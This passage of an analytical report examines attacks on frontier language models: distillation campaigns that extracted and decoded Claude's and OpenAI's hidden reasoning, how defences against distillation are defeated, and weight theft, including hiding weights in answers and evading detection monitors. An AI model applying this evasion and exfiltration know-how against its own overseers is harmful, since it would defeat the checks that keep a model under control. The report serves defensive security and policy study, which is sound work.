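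The campaigns increasingly targeted reasoning traces. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek instead used the coded references to its hidden reasoning that Claude returns so that a later request can continue from it. They saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign from the few that worked.

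Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could observe the campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's account of July 2026 describes a similar technique. According to Tom's Hardware, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decode it. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption or enter a database. The activity began on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July and ended by 28 July. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and did not say how often they worked.

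### What outsiders have confirmed

Independent researchers have confirmed that the technique could work. In early July they gave encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. The researchers published their findings in August, and OpenAI acknowledged the weaknesses.

The evidence about who ran the campaigns comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched information attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It also says that, in some cases, other companies saw the same actors on their own services. These claims are specific, but the February statement contains none of the underlying records. Johnson noted the same gap in OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot.

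The US government has made similar accusations. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates the first White House allegation of "industrial-scale campaigns" to April 2026. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. The agencies may have their own evidence, but Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the government's accusations may not be independent of Anthropic's.

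China's Ministry of Commerce denies the charge. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it says the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier*, 2026). He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch quickly between ways of accessing American models. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Kratsios also claimed the company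 had obtained advanced Nvidia processors and used others in Thailand.

Moonshot had already denied such rumours the day before. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said that K3's improvement came from an original architecture and not from copying existing models, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that doing all the research, distillation and training in 15 days would be a world record. His reply appears in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

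Xia leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers late in the student's training. His argument is therefore strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, but weaker against the claim that Fable contributed to it.

The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude. But such text is common on the internet, and the name alone doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately.

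Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had extracted Claude's reasoning between May and July, partly while K3 was in development, which supports part of the White House's claim. But most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and the attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu. The public evidence that Moonshot used Claude's outputs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it used Fable's. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers criticised the lack of evidence for the American claims, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

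### Which skills a student acquires

A student model learns best the steps that the teacher's answers show. Jiang repeated the experiment after removing the working from the teacher's answers, leaving only the final result for mathematics problems. The student's score on the competition problems fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, while its programming score hardly changed. A finished program already contains most of the steps the student needs to learn, whereas the final result of a mathematics problem omits them.

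This helps explain why the campaigns pursued reasoning traces. It doesn't show how much a hidden trace adds, because Jiang ran the teacher with its separate reasoning mode off and removed the kind of working that any customer sees in an ordinary answer. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, and a student from another developer might learn more or less.

How far a skill spreads beyond the training examples is less clear. The Shanghai project found some improvement outside mathematics. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or cyberattacks even when the collected answers contained little about either. It says this happens because general reasoning improves performance at almost everything. If this is right, a provider that blocks dangerous answers may still pass on part of the ability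 behind them. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and does not give the scores that would show the size of the effect. Better reasoning would also do little for a student model that lacks the specialised facts.

Zhipu's experience suggests that filters on a particular subject can still hinder distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking exercises, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models it considered less protected. Zhipu wanted to train on those exercises directly, which suggests it did not expect general reasoning to be enough.

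### Whether safeguards come along

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to an illicitly distilled model. This is necessarily true of filters, monitoring and account rules, which run on the provider's servers and are not part of the model's answers.

Trained refusals are different, because a student can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a student's developer that wants a useful model will usually discard those examples. Even if the developer does not try to remove the student's existing safety training, the new material may weaken that training, as everyday data did in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. The developer can add refusals afterwards, but it decides what the model refuses, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

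DeepSeek's campaign shows that a teacher model can also help create restrictions. DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. A student model may therefore have fewer restrictions than its teacher on weapons but more on politics.

### Distillation's share of the result

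Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It uses this argument to defend export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It says people who don't know about the distillation wrongly conclude that Chinese developers got around the controls through innovation.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks that distillation explains less than many people in Washington believe. He agrees that it helps developers get a model to start reasoning, but he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he thinks Moonshot developed its work on groups of cooperating agents itself. He thinks stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it. According to 李, even Dean Ball, an OpenAI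 executive who attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

Both sides have some support. Huang spoke of a technique that makes 20 trillion tokens of training text as effective as 40 trillion. As a rough calculation, if K3 trained on 20 trillion tokens and each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July contained 2,000, the exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the training text. If long reasoning traces raised the average to 10,000 tokens, the share would be only about 1%. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main training run or the chips it needs. But the Shanghai project changed a large model's behaviour with 10,750 examples, so a small share of the text can still have a large effect.

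To measure that effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. This would be extremely expensive for a model of K3's size, and Moonshot has little reason to do it publicly. Until someone publishes such a comparison, claims that distillation accounts for most of a model's ability, or almost none of it, are guesses. A developer also needs its own chips to train a model on the answers, as Anthropic itself notes.

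### Ordinary practice and fraud

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Some developers also train on the outputs of competitors' models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models, he called it general practice among AI companies. Asked whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly" (DSHR's Blog, 2026). Asia Times reports that the American company Thinking Machines used material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stages of refining its model Inkling.

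Fedasiuk concludes that governments should punish fraud, such as the use of false identities and covert, industrial-scale collection of outputs, but keep distillation itself legal. He argues that a ban on distillation would be impossible to enforce, because any legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading developers while harming everyone else.

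This is a sensible way to separate honest competition from theft, but it does not help much with containment. A customer who pays under its own name and trains a student with the provider's permission also ends up with a model outside the provider's control. The student's outputs can then be used to train other models. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train Kimi K2.5, some of Claude's skill may have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines sending Claude any requests.

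## Defences against distillation and how well they work

A provider cannot stop customers from saving its model's answers, but it can try to make those answers less useful for training by withholding part of the output or altering the text. It can also look for customers who seem to be collecting training data, or mark the answers so that it can later recognise a model trained on them.

### Holding back part of the output

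If an API returns the probability of each token, a student model can learn to imitate the teacher model from fewer answers. Early APIs often returned these probabilities, but many providers have since restricted them, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). The restrictions also deprive honest customers of a convenient indicator of the model's confidence.

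Providers also hide reasoning traces or replace them with summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that shows how much traces add, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher and a 7-billion-weight Alibaba model as the student. The student solved 68.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems after training on the teacher's answers alone, and 76.0% when reasoning traces were added.

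In this experiment, reported in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), another model wrote those traces as plausible reasoning to fit GPT-5.4 mini's visible answers and summaries. The student had scored 71.2% before any of this training, so training on the answers alone lowered its score, and the net gain with the traces was under five points. A student based on Meta's Llama gained much more, scoring 16.4% after training on answers and summaries and 52.4% after training on reconstructed traces. Providers therefore have a reason to hide their traces, but hiding them is not enough, because both students improved without seeing a genuine one.

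Even the reasoning that a commercial model shows its customers can greatly improve another model trained on it. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Llama model solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% when the training data also included visible reasoning from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI models. On harder problems, the reasoning added at most about five percentage points.

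Panfilov and colleagues also recovered the hidden traces in July. The same attacks stopped working after they told the providers, but the researchers do not say what each company changed. They recommend either keeping traces on the provider's servers, which requires extra storage, or tying each encrypted trace to the conversation it came from. Another researcher had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026 and said the providers did not accept at the time that it had security implications.

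Hiding the traces prevents honest customers from checking the model's reasoning for mistakes and from seeing what an encrypted trace contains before they share a log of their work. Panfilov and colleagues found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials inside encrypted traces in logs that people had posted publicly.

### Nine defences against a simple copier

Jiang used the distillation experiment with two Qwen models to compare nine versions of three kinds of defence. The first kind reworded the teacher's answers, the second replaced some of them with deliberately wrong ones, and the third shortened the answers or removed their working. Jiang applied each defence to the same 10,000 saved answers and trained the student the same way each time. Jiang assumed an unsophisticated copier who would send each prompt once and train on whatever came back.

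The table shows the undefended student and five of the nine versions. The last column gives the average fall in the teacher's own scores, which is a measure of what honest customers lose.

| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation, out of 10 | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
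| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Rewording answers did not harm the student, presumably because it can learn the same thing from a correct answer in different words, but it introduced errors into the code that customers received. Wrong answers made the student somewhat worse at conversation and hardly affected its mathematics. Selling wrong answers would also make little sense, and a copier who checked the answers could discard many of them.

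Removing the working was the only defence that had a large effect, but the experiment may exaggerate how much a provider gains by hiding the working alone. Under this defence, the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang describes the step as cutting the working out of finished answers, which should not make a correct result wrong. The cutting may often have removed the result too, in which case the student trained on damaged data.

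### Text that is harder to learn from

Other defences change how the teacher model selects tokens. One is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and favours tokens that the stand-in would learn badly from, while trying to keep the answer correct.

Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the stand-in:

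new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1−γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

The setting γ lies between 0 and 1, and higher values pull the answer closer to the stand-in's. Suppose the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the stand-in gives them 50% each. With γ at 0.65, the probability of the teacher's top token falls to about 68%. The teacher's output changes most where it contains information the stand-in lacks, which is the information distillation is meant to transfer to a student.

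Both methods were tested on school mathematics problems with two student models, one that trained on every answer equally and another that gave more weight to the answers that helped it most.

| Defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | Normal |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times normal |
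| Mixing with the stand-in | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times normal |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about five, about the same as the teacher's loss. The adaptive method involved no extra requests and no rewriting of the teacher's outputs, so a more determined copier could probably recover more of the lost performance. Customers would get slower and slightly less accurate answers, and some of the altered reasoning was hard to follow.

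Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether such a defence works requires first specifying how many requests the copier can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it control or see. In the usual test, the copier sends each prompt once and does not clean up the responses. Under those assumptions, antidistillation sampling reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. When Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages and allowed two requests per prompt, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings they tested.

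At stronger settings the copier needed more requests, but so would an honest customer, because they have to ask again whenever the defence spoils an answer. A copier who sent only as many requests as such a customer came close to full recovery. A request limit tight enough to prevent this would also stop customers from retrying when they got a wrong answer.

Letting customers write the opening of the model's answer, as some APIs do, removed most of the remaining protection. Anthropic dropped this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6.

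A defence that lowers a student's score can also make the service worse for customers, which the score does not show. One method for rewriting reasoning traces reportedly cut a student's score from 57.7% to 8.6% without harming the teacher's accuracy. Allouah and colleagues examined the published data and found that the typical trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, which would have left customers almost no reasoning to check.

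Companies already use some defences of this kind. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed in March 2026 that Anthropic could add fake tools to the instructions for some Claude Code sessions and could summarise the model's reasoning between calls to real tools. Nobody has published a measurement of how much either defence affects a model trained on the outputs.

### Recognising collection in the traffic

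A provider can spare most customers these drawbacks if its classifiers can identify which accounts are collecting training data, using the same comparisons between accounts that expose resale. It can then block those accounts' requests or close the accounts.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) suggest in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that the provider keep answering customers it suspects but make the answers harder to learn from. Their software adjusts the model's internal calculations so that it writes in one of four awkward styles, such as wandering into an irrelevant problem or starting down a wrong path before correcting itself. The style changes from request to request. Because the answers are odd but mostly correct, an operator may pay for a whole dataset before noticing, whereas closing the account would alert them to open another.

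On mathematics problems, giving the training answers awkward styles reduced the scores of four student models by roughly 6% to 12%. The effect was pronounced only when at least three quarters of the answers were altered. With half or fewer altered, the student did about as well as with no defence. The provider therefore has to recognise most of a copier's requests. A capable rewriting model also removed the awkward styles, and the student learned more from some of the cleaned-up answers than from the originals.

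Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector but do not test one. They also do not address what happens to honest customers whom it wrongly flags. Those customers would pay for deliberately confusing answers and could not appeal, because they would not know they had been flagged. A refusal would annoy them more at first, but the mistake would be easier to correct.

No public study measures how much traffic classifiers alone reduce a student model's performance, but their effect on the copier's costs is easier to estimate. If a provider blocks a share b of a copier's requests and the copier pays for all of them, each usable answer costs 1/(1−b) times as much, so blocking 90% makes each answer ten times as expensive. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, a set of 10,000 answers would rise from $100 to $1,000, which would deter almost no company. A set of 100 million would rise from $1 million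 to $10 million, and the copier would need far more accounts. Traffic defences are therefore more effective against large campaigns than against small, well-chosen collections.

### Marks that survive in a student

Watermarks help a provider prove distillation after it has happened. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens at each position into two groups, and the teacher model slightly favours one of them. Readers do not notice, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up a weaker form of this preference. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes how the provider can then test a suspect model for the preference.

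If the favoured group contains half of the tokens, a model that never learned from the teacher should choose from it about 5,000 times in 10,000. If the suspect model does so 5,300 times, the excess is 3 percentage points. If the choices are independent, the chance of an excess that large is at most e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.03²), or about one in 65 million, by Hoeffding's inequality. The test is easier on an open-weight student, because the owner can read its probabilities instead of collecting its answers.

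Watermarks do not make the student model worse. In *TextSeal* (2026), students improved by 10 to 15 points on school mathematics, with no significant difference between those trained on watermarked and unwatermarked material. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a watermark can affect the teacher model's usefulness, and that the provider has to add it before anyone collects the answers.

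Researchers have extended watermarking to harder cases. *Watermark Basins* (2026) looks for the watermark using only the suspect model's answers, including after its developer has trained it further on clean data. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) covers a teacher model that only scores the student model's work, and finds that the scores can pass a watermark to the student. That watermark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

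A reliable watermark would have helped in the dispute over Kimi K3 without settling every question. A faint mark could come from training on ordinary web pages that contain Claude's text, and an independent tester would need access to the provider's secret key. A positive result could support a lawsuit or sanctions, but only after the student model had been trained.

### The reported delays of late 2026

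The best sign that defences have affected real developers is a Reuters story from November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One unnamed person said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Another said such safeguards had also slowed Moonshot's development.

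New US limits on computing power make these claims hard to assess. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres outside the United States. It especially affects Moonshot, which rents the computers it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses that access entirely, which could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about the middle of 2027. This forecast estimates the effect of losing computing power, not the effect of the safeguards.

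The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule in November, because operators already providing such computing have 90 days to obtain licences. But older chip controls were in force throughout and could also have contributed. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, against 750 billion for the model that Z.AI released instead, and training on that scale can run late for many reasons. Moonshot's last flagship came out in July, so K4 was not yet late by the company's usual schedule. It is plausible that safeguards caused delays, but the claim rests on the account of one unnamed person for each company, and neither estimated how long the delay was.

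As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began to distil models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If this is true, the safeguards made Moonshot switch to other models but did not stop it from distilling. Each company's defences protect only its own model, so a capability shared by several models is only as hard to copy as the least protected of them.

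### Delay and price

The defences make distillation slower and more expensive, but there is no good evidence that they prevent it. Jiang gives a basic reason, which is that customers pay for good answers to their questions, and a student model learns from those same answers. A provider can degrade the answers for everyone, or try to degrade them only for copiers and accept that it will misidentify some users.

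How much a defence must raise the cost of distillation depends on the copier's alternatives. Libon and colleagues suggest comparing a copier's budget with the cost of getting a comparable model some other way, such as training one without a teacher. A provider that makes distillation more expensive than that alternative has protected its business, and even a few months' delay may be worth a great deal to it. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability only gains time, and a small student model that learns one narrow skill may need too few answers for any of these defences to matter.

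Libon and colleagues also warn that a defence tested only against a weak copier can give policymakers false confidence. A regulator that counts such defences towards containment should ask what the provider assumed about the copier's requests, prompts and access to the API, and require a test in which the copier adapts to the defence.

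## Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights has the original model, whereas distillation produces only an approximation of it. The thief can run the model without the provider's filters, logs or account rules, and can train away its refusals. Someone who steals a customer's API key can only send requests until the provider cancels the key.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that a thief may be able to infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

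Theft gives the thief the same access to the weights that publication would have given, but nobody else benefits. Outside researchers cannot study the stolen copy, and defenders cannot use it to prepare for attacks. The developer may not know that the copy exists, so it could patch or withdraw its hosted model and believe it had dealt with a danger while the thief kept using the old version.

### Where the weights are exposed

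Developers need copies of the weights in several places, and a thief can target whichever copy is least protected. The machines that train the model and those that answer customers' requests each hold a copy, and there may be others for backup and research. A cloud partner that hosts the model has the weights in its own data centres. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

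RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help someone steal weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a flaw in software or using an employee's password. Others involve bribing or blackmailing staff, tampering with a supplier's equipment, or entering the building. Strong defences against one category do not make up for weak ones against another.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that staff work through software that lets them use a model but not copy it, much as Redwood Research proposed for a company's own researchers.

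Outside testing can increase the risk of theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) puts model theft first among seven categories of risk from such testing. It also notes that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without information they need. A regulator that requires outside testing before the next stage of release should therefore specify how much access the testers need. Many tests require only an API, and testers who need the weights could examine them on the developer's premises.

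A competitor may also learn how to build a similar model without taking any weights, and an API-only rule does not cover that knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that people can pass on some technical secrets in a brief conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and matches each class with a security level (SL). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

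| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
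| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

These levels are expert judgments, not measured rates of success. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two and disagreed most about the top one. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

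RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It did not think a developer could use standard products and practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a particular problem for an API-only model, which has to be connected to answer customers. RAND's SL5 design exempts such production use from network isolation and calls for new hardware to protect the weights there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a first version of the SL5 requirements, but developers still have to build systems that meet them.

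### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about which level a given developer has reached. The FAR.AI speaker said this information was not public and could offer only her own estimate. Developers disclose more about their aims and commitments in their published policies.

Anthropic's policy ties security measures to a model's capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 revision turned some measures, including SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not implement the required protections in time. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that its security must now also protect against insiders.

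Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires SL4 across the industry, a company that falls short of that level is by its own account not safe enough. Anthropic's argument has some force when several companies have similar models, because a state that cannot steal from one can steal from another. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, as Anthropic appeared to have with Mythos in June 2026.

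Anthropic now publishes risk reports with a section on its security controls. Its current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), provides for external review of these reports and for redactions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the defences would help attackers. But readers then have to rely on the reviewers, and a regulator would need confidential access to check the claims.

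Even senior legislators have had to ask for this information. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alexandra Alper of Reuters reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that he asked what they were doing to protect their weights. He warned that theft by China could erase the American lead in AI with a click, and that theft by a hostile group could endanger all humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

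### How long a transfer takes

The size of a large model can give its defenders time. One trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can move them in about 13 minutes. If defenders limit outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the transfer takes 1,000 days.

Compression shortens both times. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply and need the result to work immediately, whereas a thief can accept a much smaller file that needs expensive repair. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They repaired it with further training on one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text in its original training. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same repair training did no better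 than guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the model's knowledge.

The table applies several levels of compression to a model with one trillion weights.

| Bits per weight | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 2,000 days |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 1,000 days |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 144 days |
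| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 10 seconds | 12.5 days |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that such compression may be possible because the weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed close to their original values when compressed to 0.1 bits each. That measurement does not show how well the model would answer questions after repair. Even the third row assumes that a result from a small model holds for one several hundred times larger. The researchers found signs that larger models compress better, but repairing a larger model would take much more computing power.

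A faster transfer gives the defender fewer chances to notice. If the chance of detection is p each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1−p)^T. If we assume p is 1%, a thief who needs 1,000 days has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success. The chance rises to about 24% if the theft takes 144 days, and to 88% if it takes 12.5 days.

### What an outbound limit assumes

A limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data protects the weights only if it covers every way data can leave the building. It does not stop an employee from carrying out a drive. An attacker who controls the machines may also be able to switch off a limit set in software, which is one reason to build it into the hardware, as RAND's SL4 requires.

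The limit on outgoing data must also apply to all servers combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the model from each. If each server could send one gigabyte a day, the attacker could steal a one-terabyte model in less than two and a half hours.

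A popular service cannot keep its total that low. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text service receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At about six bytes a word, that is 30 kilobytes, so one gigabyte would cover only about 33,000 users a day. A service with 100 million users would send out three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in this example. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to business. A strict limit is easier to justify for machines that store weights or run experiments than for those that serve the public.

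### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a serving machine can hide stolen data in its answers to customers. At many points in an answer, several next tokens are reasonable, and the attacker's choice between them can stand for a 0 or a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account collects the answers and decodes them.

Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server repeat the calculation. The service picks tokens using random numbers generated from a known starting value, called a seed, so both servers should pick the same ones. Small numerical differences still change a few tokens even when nobody has tampered with them, and an attacker can hide data among these changes. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. The researchers estimate that this would extend the theft of a one-terabyte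 model from about one day to more than 200, if the service sends out about a terabyte a day. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits each would reduce the 200 days to about 29.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) improved the check by adding up weak signs of tampering across many answers. Its monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in these tests. An attacker who knew the seed could change only tokens that were almost tied, where honest errors also occur. On one of the four models, the monitor detected none of these attacks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token.

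Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think such low rates could slow theft enough to protect a whole model, but not small secrets. Even the protection for a whole model is uncertain if the provider is very busy. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing one terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. If the provider produced one trillion tokens a day and the attacker controlled every server, the theft would take about 260 days, or 38 days if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each. The monitor might catch the attacker in that time, but the experiment did not test this.

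Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it. This reassures a company worried about competitors more than a regulator worried about weapons, because an old model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear.

### Recovering weights through the API

Customers can sometimes work out a small part of a model's weights using only the API. Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing part of a production language model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20.

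The model's final layer converts its internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for every possible token. The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but because their scores all come from the same h numbers, they can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can count those ways to find h, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The scores also reveal the layer's weights, apart from some mathematical ambiguity. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Carlini and colleagues found h and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

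A thief could not run the model with this layer alone. In a model with one trillion weights, 100,000 possible tokens and an h of 10,000, the layer would contain one billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Brown and colleagues mention that in 2016 researchers recovered all the weights of a far simpler kind of model through an API. But a language model has many layers, and the further a layer is from the output, the harder it is to reach. The limits many providers now place on token scores also make such attacks more difficult.

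### The record of theft

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, as Alper notes in her report on Khanna's letters. In 2024 RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Whether such a leak counts as a release depends on how the law defines "release".

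Public leaks are much easier to count than secret thefts. When someone puts the weights online, anyone can find them, but a thief who copies them for private use leaves the original in place and doesn't have to show anyone the copy. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by skilled attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also keep it quiet to avoid alarming its customers and investors.

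Suppose five secret thefts had occurred, each with a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the lack of known cases would be weak evidence about whether any had occurred. If each theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be about 0.03%, and the lack of known cases would be reassuring.

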